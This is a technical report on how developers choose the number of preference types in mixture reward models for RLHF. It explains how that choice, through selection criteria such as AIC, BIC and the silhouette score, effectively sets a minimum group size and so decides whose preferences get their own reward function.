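# Choosing the number of preference types in a reward model: a decision about whose preferences are represented

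## How a reward model comes to have a fixed number of preference types

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices to score new responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Because annotators disagree, some researchers have replaced the single reward function with several, one for each of a small number, K, of preference types. A preference type is a group of annotators, inferred from their choices, whom the model treats as sharing one reward function.

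Suppose a developer has 100 annotators. Fifty-five like detailed answers and 37 like brief ones. The remaining eight read English as a second language and consistently pick answers in plain words without idioms, whatever the length. The developer sees only the picks and has to choose between two types and three. With two, the model will probably learn a "detailed" type and a "brief" type, and each of the eight will be assigned to whichever fits them less badly. With three, the eight may get a reward function of their own, or the third type may instead reflect some division among the other 92.

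Developers of such models have mostly treated the number of preference types, K, as an ordinary statistical setting, to be chosen by trying a few values and keeping one that predicts well. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats K as a hyperparameter, a setting the developer fixes before training. It reports that too small a K may miss some of the variety in people's preferences, but that performance stays fairly stable as K rises. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats K as a hyperparameter and reports no significant gain beyond K = 12.

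This report examines the claim that choosing K, the number of preference types, also decides whose preferences the system represents, because K determines which groups get their own reward function and which are absorbed into a larger group. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the ordinary single reward model, where K = 1. They argue that fitting one score to people who disagree requires some way of reconciling their preferences, and that describing the fit as mere estimation hides the choice of an aggregation rule, the rule that turns several preferences into one decision. It is less obvious that this criticism applies to a choice between two types and three, and judging that requires knowing how the types are formed.

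### One reward function for everybody

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A to some prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The chance that the annotator picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward function to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible.

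The reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is choosing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the data but is never an input to the model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when groups make conflicting choices, the model minimizes its training loss by predicting the average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

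Suppose the hundred annotators compare two answers of equal length, one idiomatic and one plain. The 92 pick the idiomatic answer 70% of the time, and the eight pick it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.92 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.652, so the best single reward function scores the idiomatic answer 0.63 higher and predicts a 65% chance that any annotator will pick it. That is close to right for the 92 but wrong for the eight, who pick the plain answer 90% of the time.

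The fit averages people's choice probabilities, not how much each person values a response, so it hardly reflects how strongly a small group feels. If the eight became far more insistent and picked the idiomatic answer only 1% of the time, the mean of the hundred people's own reward gaps would fall from 0.60 to 0.41, but the fitted gap would fall only from 0.63 to 0.60. A developer can't correct this from anonymous records. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method in a broad class, which includes most practical ones, can recover from such records how widely people's reward gaps vary. It also shows that this variation can be recovered from pairs of comparisons when the same person labelled both.

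With many candidate responses, the fitted model averages over the alternatives as well as the annotators. Given unlimited data and a free choice of score for every response, it ranks responses by their Borda score from voting theory, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues note that this favours responses with broad, moderate acceptance over those that divide people.

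Averaging would be the right treatment if the eight were making mistakes, but evidence from real annotators suggests that much disagreement has other causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, and found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They attribute most of the disagreement to individual taste, with over 75% of it influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or a prompt open to more than one reading. Standard reward models nevertheless scored one response above the other by about as much on the divided pairs as on the agreed ones. The findings about annotators are good evidence against treating dissent as noise, but weaker evidence for preference types, because they looked at disagreement one pair at a time, and a type requires the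 same people to take the same side across many pairs.

### Several reward functions

A mixture reward model replaces the one reward function with K of them, r₁ to r_K, and gives each a weight. Writing σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns a gap in scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, the model is

P(A preferred to B) = w₁·σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + w_K·σ(r_K(A) − r_K(B))

The weights are positive and sum to one, and each stands for a type's share of the annotators or of the data. Using several reward functions can improve on using one. Shen and colleagues prove that if the population consists of subgroups with different reward functions, a single Bradley-Terry model will always have some error, however flexible it is. Their lower bound on the loss rises as the subgroups' choice probabilities differ more.

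The developer doesn't know in advance which annotators belong to which type, so the fitting has to find the memberships and the reward functions together. The standard method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between the two. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version that assigns each annotator to a single type. It starts with K reward models, one for each type. For each annotator and each reward model, it multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's picks. It then assigns the annotator to the type whose model gives the largest product.

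Small differences in probability compound quickly in such a product. If one reward model gives each of an annotator's ten picks a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4, the first product is about 270 times the second. Once every annotator has been assigned to a type, the developer refits each type's reward model on only its own members' comparisons, using the same loss as before. The refitted models predict some annotators' picks better and others' worse than the old ones did, so a few annotators change type. The developer repeats the assignment and refitting until the memberships stop changing.

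With K = 2, suppose the eight plain-language readers are grouped with the 37 who like brief answers, perhaps because short answers leave less room for idioms. If everyone judged equally many pairs, the eight supply 18% of the data on which the developer refits that type. Its reward function then slightly favours plain words, which makes the eight more likely to stay in that type. The procedure converges as designed, without ever comparing this arrangement with one that has three types.

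Li and colleagues use a softer version that gives each item a probability of belonging to each type, refits every reward function with those probabilities as weights, and resets each type's overall weight to its average probability across the data. Each item in their model is a single ranking of responses, not a person. In Shen and colleagues' model, each item is a single comparison, and the weights can change with the prompt, so one person's choices may fall under one reward function for a medical question and another for a joke. K in these two models therefore counts kinds of judgement, which need not correspond to kinds of people.

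In every version, K must be chosen first because the assignment step picks the best of K reward models, which must exist before they can be compared. MaxMin-RLHF lists the number of user clusters among its algorithm's inputs, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) lists "Number of clusters K" among its algorithm's requirements. Li and colleagues also require K, but they call the fixed number of components a limitation and leave adapting it as new data arrive as an open problem.

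*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) defines a mapping from annotators to K types with K already given, although it describes its procedure as learning the optimal number of clusters. Its experiment divided 21 real annotators into two groups. The reward models for the groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one model fitted to everybody. Splitting the annotators therefore improved accuracy by about one percentage point over a single model that was barely better than guessing.

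The loop can leave a type with very few members or none, but it cannot add types, so K is the maximum number of types in use. A developer can run the whole procedure for several values of K and compare the results by a selection criterion, a statistical rule such as accuracy on held-out data, but someone still has to choose the rule and the range of values.

### The MaxMin-RLHF experiments

MaxMin-RLHF was an early and influential use of this method on language models, and its experiments clearly show what happens to a minority's preferences under a single reward function. In the larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred responses that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The researchers then trained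 a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences in different ratios and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Groups counted equally | Groups weighted by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
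| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

As the mixture went from even to 10:1, accuracy for the minority fell from 0.704 to 0.42, while accuracy for the majority rose from 0.668 to 0.716. Most of the minority's drop came early. At 2:1 its accuracy was already below 0.5, which means the reward model scored the response the minority rejected above the one it chose more often than not.

The last column is calculated from the two accuracy columns and does not appear in the original. It gives the overall accuracy a developer would see if the test data had the same mix of people as the training data, as they often do. At 10:1 it is 0.689, slightly higher than the 0.686 for the even mixture, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have no sign that anything had gone wrong for one annotator in eleven. The case for treating K as a routine setting relies on summary scores that change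 little as K rises, and those scores could hide the same problem. The averages in Shen and colleagues' tests give each attribute equal weight, so this exact objection does not apply to them. But those attributes, such as humour or factual accuracy, come from the datasets' labels, and a preference outside them would not affect the score.

The researchers wrote two opposed instructions for simulated annotators, mixed 30 training users from each group, and set K to two. With two reward models instead of one, EM sorted the annotators correctly by the fourth round. Because the researchers had built in the two types, the experiment tested whether EM could recover a known division. It did not test how to choose the number of types. A smaller experiment with film reviews also had two built-in types, with 80% of the preference data favouring positive sentiment and 20% favouring brevity.

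When Li and colleagues ran MaxMin-RLHF as a baseline, it placed only 27.2% of rankings in the correct one of four clusters, where guessing would give about 25%. The task was harder because the method had to place each ranking without pooling one person's many choices. Their own method reached 70.9%. They too set K to the number of clusters they had built into the data, which was four in that test and 12 in another that used 12 demographic profiles. The second test is the one in which raising K above 12 brought no significant gain, so that result is little evidence of where gains would level off with annotators whose divisions the researchers had not set.

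### What developers do with the types

Once the reward functions exist, a developer can use them in different ways. One is routing, or sending each user to the type, or blend of types, that suits them. Shen and colleagues train a small network to do this from about 50 examples per attribute, each with a note on what the user wants. Halpern and colleagues list other uses, which include showing the user several answers side by side, distilling them into a consensus statement, and sampling from the different policies (the language model's ways of responding), which preserves the population's variety over many conversations. These uses correspond roughly to three aims that *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes: steerable pluralism (adapting to a chosen perspective), Overton pluralism (presenting the range of reasonable answers) and distributional pluralism (matching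 the spread of views in a population).

*BA-DPO* (2026) points out that each reward function has its own best policy, so a mixture method ends up training K policies. The expense of training them is a practical reason to keep K small, whatever the annotators are like. Chakraborty and colleagues instead train one policy for everybody, using an egalitarian rule that at each step improves the score of whichever type is currently worst off. How much a group gains under such a rule depends on how the types divide people up, so the eight plain-language readers can count as the worst-off type only if they have a type of their own.

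## What the data can settle about the number of types

If annotators fell into a definite number of types and the data could reveal it, whether the eight plain-language readers should have their own type would be a factual question. But there may be no such number, or the comparisons a developer has collected may not be able to reveal it. A developer can also ask which K works best for some purpose, such as predicting choices or serving every group about equally well, without assuming that any K is the true one. These questions need different evidence, but in practice developers tend to answer them together by computing a selection criterion for several values of K and keeping the K that scores best.

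### What the common criteria measure

To measure held-out accuracy, the developer sets some comparisons aside, fits the model on the rest, and counts how often the fitted model gives the higher score to the response the annotator picked. With several types, each test annotator also needs some comparisons in the fitting data so that the developer knows which reward function to apply. Adding types nearly always improves the fit to the training data, but it improves held-out accuracy only if the new types capture patterns that recur in the held-out comparisons. Held-out accuracy doesn't reflect the model's confidence (a correct prediction made at 51% counts the same as one made at 99%), and a group that supplies few comparisons has little effect on it.

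AIC and BIC, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, use all the data for fitting and charge the model for its complexity. Write L for the probability that the fitted model gives to all the observed choices, p for the number of adjustable parameters and n for the number of observations. Then

AIC = 2p − 2 log L

BIC = p log n − 2 log L

and the developer keeps the K with the lowest value. AIC approximates how well the model would predict new data. BIC approximates how probable the model is given the data, if all the candidates were equally probable beforehand. BIC charges more per parameter whenever n is at least 8, so it tends to select fewer types, and either charge implies a minimum size for a group that gets its own type.

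Suppose the 100 annotators judge 100 pairs each, and each reward function is a weighted sum of 20 features of the response. A third type adds 21 parameters (20 feature weights and the type's share) and, in this example, raises log L by 60. AIC requires a gain of more than 21, so it selects three types. BIC with n = 10,000 comparisons requires a gain of more than 97, so it selects two. But one person's choices are not independent, so a statistician could reasonably argue that n should be the 100 annotators. BIC then requires a gain of only about 48 and selects three types from the same data and fitted models.

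Neither formula can be applied directly to reward models built on large language models. Coin-flipping gives a log L of about −0.69 per comparison and perfect prediction gives zero, so no model can gain more than about 6,900 over coin-flipping on 10,000 comparisons. Under AIC, a reward model with a billion parameters would need a gain of over a billion. Taken literally, both criteria would favor coin-flipping over even one such reward model, and so would also rule out adding a second.

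The silhouette score ignores prediction and looks at geometry. The developer represents each annotator as a point, for instance by their past choices, and sorts the points into clusters. For each annotator, let a be the average distance to the other members of their own cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The annotator's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

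which runs from −1 to 1. With a = 2 and b = 5 it is 0.6. The developer averages the scores and keeps the K with the highest average. This favours compact clusters with clear gaps between them, under whatever measure of distance the developer has chosen. The score is undefined for K = 1, so it can never show that the annotators form a single type.

These criteria can select different numbers of types for the same annotators. Christian Hennig (2015) argues in the handbook chapter *Clustering strategy and method selection* that we should expect this. In his view, the criteria "implicitly define what the best number of clusters is" rather than estimate a true number that exists independently of them, so the user has to decide which definition suits the application.

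### Whether there is a true number of types

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2018) distinguishes two aims of clustering. A biologist who sorts animals into species has a realist aim, because the biologist hopes to find a structure that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. A company that divides its customers into segments has a constructive aim, because the segments need only be useful, even if the customers vary smoothly. Many cases fall between the two, such as social class. Marx took classes to be real and defined them by ownership of the means of production. Others define them by occupation, education or wealth, or treat them as convenient divisions of a continuous range of inequality.

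Hennig argues that even someone looking for real clusters must decide what counts as real. The division between men and women is meaningful, but if they give similar answers to an attitude survey, clustering the answers would miss it. Likewise, the eight plain-language readers are a real group whatever they pick, but we couldn't find them with any criterion if the prompts never led to a choice between idiomatic and plain wording.

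One of Hennig's examples shows that the number of clusters can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data. The example is a mixture of five Gaussian (bell-shaped) components, two of which share a centre, so the combined distribution has only four peaks. At a suitable density cut-off, it has three separate regions of high density. The number of clusters is therefore five, four or three, depending on whether a cluster means a component, a peak or a dense region. Hennig concludes that researchers who want to find true clusters must specify which kind of truth they are after, and should do so openly.

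A mixture reward model defines a type as a group of people who share one reward function. Taken literally, this definition would probably give nearly every annotator a separate type, because hardly any two people weigh length, tone and accuracy in exactly the same way. A developer who wants three types or twelve must therefore use a looser definition, such as people who agree on most comparisons, or people whose preferences are visibly separated from everyone else's. These looser definitions can yield different numbers of types.

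Some numbers of types are still better than others, and Hennig agrees. Hennig takes from the philosopher Hasok Chang the idea that reality is whatever is not subject to one's will, and expects researchers to revise their concept of a cluster when the data don't fit it. A realist can make a much stronger argument. Suppose annotators fall into two camps that pick opposite responses nearly every time, with nobody in between. A developer who splits the annotators at random and clusters each half separately will find the same two camps in both halves, and so will a developer who uses another algorithm. K = 1 is then plainly wrong, because it predicts one camp's choices worse than a coin toss would, as happened to the simulated minority in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments. K = 50 is also wrong, because 48 of the divisions would reflect accidents of the sample and would not reappear in the other half.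 Disagreement about borderline cases does not make clear cases like this one a matter of convention.

Simulations support the realist, at least where the model is correct. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) explains that a suitable Bayesian method converges on the true number of components as data accumulate, provided that the model describes each component correctly and that no two different mixtures give the same distribution. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) tested such methods on 50 simulated datasets with four components, the smallest of which supplied only 1% of the data but lay well apart from the others. With 500 observations, the estimates clustered tightly around four. With 10,000, two ways of summarising the results gave exactly four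 in all 50 datasets, even under a model known to add tiny spurious clusters. A group of eight in a hundred is therefore large enough to find in principle, if its choices differ clearly from those of other groups.

How far this helps with real annotators depends on whether there are gaps between their preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) build their method on discrete types. They acknowledge that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend types as a standard approximation. If they are right about the spectrum, the realist's clear case is uncommon. The data would still rule out any K that predicts badly or yields types that do not reappear in a second sample, but the choice among the remaining values would depend on how "type" is defined.

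### What more data does when the model is slightly wrong

A large dataset may not settle how many components a mixture has, even if everyone agrees to count components. In *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) study a researcher who gives every possible number of components some prior probability and then updates on the data. They prove that, for a wide class of models, if the model's description of a single component is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number goes to zero as the data grow. Larger datasets keep favouring more components, so the estimate never settles.

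In symbols, for every finite k,

P(k components | first N observations) → 0 as N → ∞

with probability one. The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from a distribution that is not itself a finite mixture of the model's components.
- Mixtures of the model's components can nevertheless come as close as one likes to that distribution, and the prior gives some probability to mixtures within any given distance of it.
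- The components change continuously with their parameters, and no two different mixtures produce the same distribution, a property called mixture-identifiability.
- When a component's parameters run off to extreme values, the component either flattens out or collapses towards a spike. Cai and colleagues call this having degenerate limits.

Gaussian components, the commonest choice in practice, meet the conditions on components.

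The proof first shows that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on mixtures closer and closer to the true distribution. It then shows that mixtures with at most k components can't come arbitrarily close to that distribution. If they could, the conditions on the components would guarantee that some mixture with at most k components equalled it, and by assumption none does. So for any k, the posterior probability of k or fewer components approaches zero as the dataset grows.

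Cai and colleagues also show that the error can be very small. They drew 99% of a dataset from two Gaussian components and 1% from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The posterior still moved to higher numbers of components as the dataset grew. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, a Gaussian mixture matched the accepted number of cell types when they used 100 cells, but the number rose as they added more, so the match depended on the sample size.

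Developers of reward models usually cap K, and the cap affects the result. If the prior caps the number of components, and the posterior comes to concentrate on a suitably bounded set of mixtures that use exactly the maximum number, the posterior probability of that maximum goes to one. In one experiment, a Gaussian mixture capped at six components settled on six, although the data came from two Laplace components. So if a developer tries every K up to ten and ten fits best, the result may reflect little more than the cap.

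The practical damage may be smaller than the theorem suggests. Chaumeny and colleagues analysed the same 3,005 mouse cells, which have seven accepted types. A model that allowed for correlations between genes most often gave eight components. A cruder model that ignored them gave 16 or 18, mostly by splitting the larger clusters. They conjecture that misspecified models tend only to split true clusters, so the results stay fairly easy to interpret even when the count is far off. A biologist can merge the pieces by eye, but someone who wanted the count itself would have got more than twice the accepted number. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may still be useful for a finite sample if researchers account for how it depends on the amount of data.

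None of this work concerns preferences, so applying it to reward models is an inference, though the analogy is close in one respect. If the 55 people who like detail differ even slightly among themselves, a single reward function cannot describe them all exactly, and no small number of types is exactly right. A developer who collected ten times as many comparisons might then find evidence for more types, even though the people had not changed. Hennig makes the same point about BIC, which selects more and more clusters as the data grow if the model is inexact.

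However, the theorem's assumptions may fail for preference data. If every annotator answers the same ten two-way comparisons, only 1,024 patterns of answers are possible. A mixture of at most 1,024 types can then exactly reproduce the answers of any population of Bradley-Terry choosers, however varied, so their variety alone could not make K grow without limit. Mixture-identifiability also fails for one of the most common kinds of preference data, which is a separate obstacle to finding K.

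### What comparisons without names conceal

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine its value. Many preference datasets consist of separate two-way comparisons with no record of who made them. These data show only how often, on average, people pick one response over the other in each pair, and many different populations can share the same averages.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for a simple class of reward functions. Each response has a list of features, each annotator has a list of weights, β, and the annotator's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, −β. If the first half picks response A with probability 0.9, the second half picks it with probability 0.1, and the average is 0.5. The average is 0.5 for every pair of responses and every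 β, so no number of anonymous comparisons can reveal β. This includes β = 0, where everyone is indifferent, so the data cannot distinguish one indifferent type (K = 1) from two types with opposite preferences (K = 2).

Offering a third option breaks the tie. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one half of the population and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half, and each person picks a favourite from all three. Every two-way comparison between them still comes out at 50%, but the three-way choices do not come out equal:

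| Population | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed types, half each | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| One indifferent type | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Few people in the opposed population choose the middle option, because each half has a favourite at one end. Jeremy Fox and other economists proved a general theorem of this kind in 2012, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate. It shows that with unlimited annotators, a single choice by each annotator from three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. For the theorem to hold, the distribution must not have extremely heavy tails, the responses' features must vary freely in every direction around zero, and the options people see must not depend on their preferences.

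A developer who uses only two-way comparisons can avoid the problem by recording who made each one. In the example, a person from the opposed population picks A over B and then B over C about 39% of the time, while an indifferent person does so 25% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* relies on the same kind of information. Recovering each person's full set of weights takes far more data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that each person must make at least as many suitably varied comparisons as there are weights, which is unmanageable for realistic reward models.

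They also tested three-way choices with a method called EM-DPO, which uses the same alternating procedure as other mixture methods but trains a language model for each type directly, without a separate reward model. They simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and let each simulated user make a single choice. When users chose among three options, the best of the trained models predicted 58.4% of choices correctly for each of the two opposites, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when users chose between two. For the third personality, which had no opposite, accuracy was slightly lower with three options (63.4% against 65.1%). Some improvement was expected because a three-way choice carries more information than a two-way choice, but the improvement appeared only for the opposites, where the theory predicts it. It was modest, and accuracy remained below the 71% to 77% reached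 by models trained on larger datasets with the true personality labels.

The positive theorem covers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave the question open for other reward models. Even where the theorem applies, the data identify a distribution of weights, which may be one smooth spread with no distinct types to count.

### Choosing K for a purpose: a test on film choices

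A developer who gives up on a true K can still try several values and see which works best. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters et al., 2026) does this with P-GRPO, a training method from Apple. The standard method, GRPO, has a language model produce several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that earn more reward than the batch average. P-GRPO instead compares each answer's reward with the average so far for the user's cluster, so a cluster of users who are hard to please gets as strong a training signal as one of users who are easy to please.

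Wang and colleagues tested it on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. The language model Qwen3-8B received a user's profile and recent viewing and had to pick the film the user watched next from a short list, which held four films during training. They grouped users by age group, gender and occupation with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Because these clusters are demographic, not preference types inferred from choices, the experiment is only an analogue of choosing K in a mixture reward model. They varied k from 1 to 50 and recorded overall accuracy and the gap between the clusters with the highest and lowest accuracy.

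| Number of clusters (k) | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy over k = 1 | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7299 | none | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.7522 | 0.022 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.7566 | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| 15 | 0.7520 | 0.022 | 0.102 |
| 20 | 0.7566 | 0.027 | 0.069 |
| 25 | 0.7612 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 30 | 0.7467 | 0.017 | 0.169 |
| 50 | 0.7409 | 0.011 | 0.269 |

Accuracy peaks at k = 25, and the gap is smallest at k = 20. A separate silhouette analysis also gave 20. Wang and colleagues attribute the wider gaps at 30 and 50 to clusters with too little data to learn from.

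Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to justify choosing one k over another. The sweep gives one figure per k, without error bars, but the same paper's tests of three methods against standard GRPO on this dataset give some idea of scale. One method's gain of 0.038 was statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the other two gained 0.034 (p = 0.054) and 0.018 (p = 0.085), narrowly missing the usual 5% level. In the sweep, k = 25 leads k = 10 and k = 20 by 0.005, and all the accuracies from k = 5 to k = 25 lie within 0.01 of each other, so the peak at 25 could easily be chance. The difference of 0.031 between k = 1 and k = 25 is more likely to be real, though it is also smaller than the one significant gain.

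The clusters carry information about what people watch. With k fixed at 10, Wang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the users' cluster labels with random ones. Accuracy fell steadily from 0.7566 with correct labels to 0.7203 with wholly random labels, close to the 0.7190 of standard GRPO. A realist can fairly cite this as evidence that some groupings are better than others. But the experiment doesn't favour 10 clusters over 20, because it didn't vary k.

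The gap between the best and worst clusters varies much more than accuracy does, but it is harder to interpret. A single cluster has no best and worst, so the 0.101 for k = 1 must come from some other grouping of the users. If the remaining rows use their own k clusters, the gap will tend to widen as k rises even when the model serves everyone equally well, because there are more clusters that could have extreme scores and fewer test questions in each. With 10,000 test questions divided equally among the clusters and a true accuracy of 75% in every cluster, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 0.02 at k = 5, 0.07 at k = 20 and 0.14 at k = 50. On those assumptions, the 0.269 at k = 50 is too wide to be explained by chance, although chance would explain more of it if the clusters were unequal in size. The differences among the gaps from k = 5 to k = 25 are much less certain.

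The agreement between the smallest gap and the silhouette score is the best evidence in the sweep for a particular number, but it is a single agreement that could be chance. If each measure's best value were equally likely to be any of the seven from 5 to 50, the two would match one time in seven. The silhouette score also measures how neatly users cluster by age, gender and occupation. A high score at 20 shows that their demographic profiles group well into 20 clusters, not that they have 20 kinds of taste in films.

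The sweep gives a developer reason to avoid 1 and 50 types, and probably 30. Between 5 and 25, a developer who wants the fewest clusters to maintain could choose 5 and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. A developer who cares most about the worst-served cluster would lean towards 20.

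## The smallest group that gets its own type

A developer who uses a selection criterion to choose K also decides, usually without noticing, how large a group must be to get its own type. The threshold share is the smallest share of the data a group can make up and still get its own type under a given procedure. The formulas for AIC and BIC don't include a minimum group size, but one can be derived from them in a few lines of algebra.

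### The threshold hidden in AIC and BIC

Suppose a group supplies a share s of the n comparisons, and its own reward function would raise the log-likelihood of its choices by D per comparison on average. (With natural logarithms, the unit of D is the nat.) The group makes ns comparisons, so its own type adds about nsD to log L. If the type brings p extra parameters, AIC accepts it when nsD exceeds p, and BIC accepts it when nsD exceeds (p/2) ln n. Dividing by nD gives the threshold shares:

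AIC: s > p / (nD)

BIC: s > p ln n / (2nD)

D depends on how badly the existing model predicts the group's choices. The plain-language readers pick a plain answer over an idiomatic one 90% of the time, but a single reward function for everybody predicts that they will do so 34.8% of the time. A reward function that predicted 90% would gain an average of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.348) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.652), or about 0.67 nats, on each of these comparisons. If they make up 15% of all comparisons, and the group chooses like everyone else on the rest, D is about 0.15 × 0.67, or 0.1.

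Suppose the developer now recruits 200 annotators in the same proportions as before and gives each of them 50 comparisons. The 16 plain-language readers then supply 8% of the 10,000 comparisons, and giving them their own type would raise the log-likelihood by 80 nats. Each reward function is a weighted sum of 50 features, so a new type adds 51 parameters, one for each weight and one for the type's share.

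| Criterion | Total comparisons | Gain required (nats) | Threshold share | Group members needed among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 10,000 | 51 | 5.1% | 11 |
| BIC, with n as the 200 annotators | 10,000 | 135 | 13.5% | 28 |
| BIC, with n as the comparisons | 10,000 | 235 | 23.5% | 47 |
| AIC | 100,000 | 51 | 0.5% | 2 |
| BIC, with n as the comparisons | 100,000 | 294 | 2.9% | 6 |

With 10,000 comparisons, the sixteen readers get their own type under AIC but not under either version of BIC. With ten times as many comparisons from the same people, a group of six would get its own type under BIC. The criterion in effect sets a minimum group size, as an electoral threshold does, although nobody chose that size.

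The calculation assumes that the developer knows who belongs to the group. A mixture model has to infer membership, which lowers the likelihood. For a type with a weight of 8%, the loss is up to −ln 0.08, or 2.5 nats, per member, which is half of what each member's 50 comparisons add to the gain. Across all 200 annotators, the loss could reduce the gain from 80 nats to as little as 24, and the type would then fail AIC as well. The limit on the loss per person stays the same however many comparisons they make, so the loss matters much less when each annotator judges 500 pairs.

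The calculation also holds the pooled model fixed. Refitting that model without the group would improve its predictions for everyone else and, in this example, add about 9% to the gain.

BIC has a weaker justification for mixtures than for most models. Its usual derivation assumes that the log-likelihood falls away from its peak like a parabola in every direction. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, explain that this assumption fails when a mixture has more components than are needed to fit the data. If two types are enough, a third type with zero weight can have any reward function without changing the fit.

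They simulated the problem with a mixture of two bell curves. The true Bayesian penalty grew with the logarithm of the sample size at a rate of 2.98 when the data came from two separate curves, close to the 3 used in BIC, but at only 1.62 when the data came from a single curve. BIC can therefore penalize a doubtful extra type too heavily, and a full Bayesian calculation might give a threshold below 23.5%. Drton and Plummer add that BIC still finds the true number of components in many such settings, given enough data and a correct model.

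On real data, BIC often errs in the other direction. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) reports that it tends strongly to choose many components, or even the highest number allowed. This fits Hennig's point about inexact models, and the threshold formula explains it, since even a tiny D gives a large nsD when n is large.

### What raises and lowers the threshold

AIC requires 510 comparisons from the plain-language readers, no matter how many other people take part. BIC requires about 2,350 when n is 10,000 and about 2,940 when n is 100,000. Under both criteria, the group needs a minimum number of comparisons to get its own type, and the threshold share is that number divided by the size of the dataset.

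Whether a group gets its own type depends on its share of the comparisons, which can differ widely from its share of the population. Suppose plain-language readers make up 8% of the people who will use the system, but they sign up as annotators half as often as others and each completes half as many comparisons. They would supply about 2% of the data, which is below both thresholds at 10,000 comparisons.

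A group's distinctiveness can matter more than its size. With 10,000 comparisons, under BIC a group that supplies 5% of them gets its own type if D is 0.5, but a group that supplies 20% does not if D is 0.1. D depends partly on the prompts. If 30% of the comparisons, rather than 15%, were between idiomatic and plain answers, D would double and every threshold in the table would halve, without any change in the readers' preferences.

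Adding features to the reward function raises the threshold, because each new type then adds more parameters to the penalty. With 500 features instead of 50 and the same D, AIC's threshold at 10,000 comparisons would be 50%. BIC's would be 231%, so no group could get its own type. A developer who adds features to describe people more accurately might therefore end up with fewer types.

### Minimum class sizes in latent class analysis

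Psychologists and medical researchers often set an explicit minimum group size. They use latent class analysis, a kind of mixture model that infers unobserved groups ("classes") from people's answers to categorical questions, and they must also choose the number of classes. Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, compared the advice in published tutorials with 313 analyses. Most of the tutorials advise against any class that holds fewer than 50 people, less than 5% of the sample, or both.

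The tutorials' reasons are mainly statistical. A very small class may come from a quirk in the data, such as extreme values on one variable. Rare classes are also hard to recover from small samples, so a solution that contains one may be unstable. And if two solutions fit about equally well, parsimony favours the one without an additional small class. These are reasons to doubt that a small class is real or well measured, but they don't justify ignoring a small group that the researcher knows exists.

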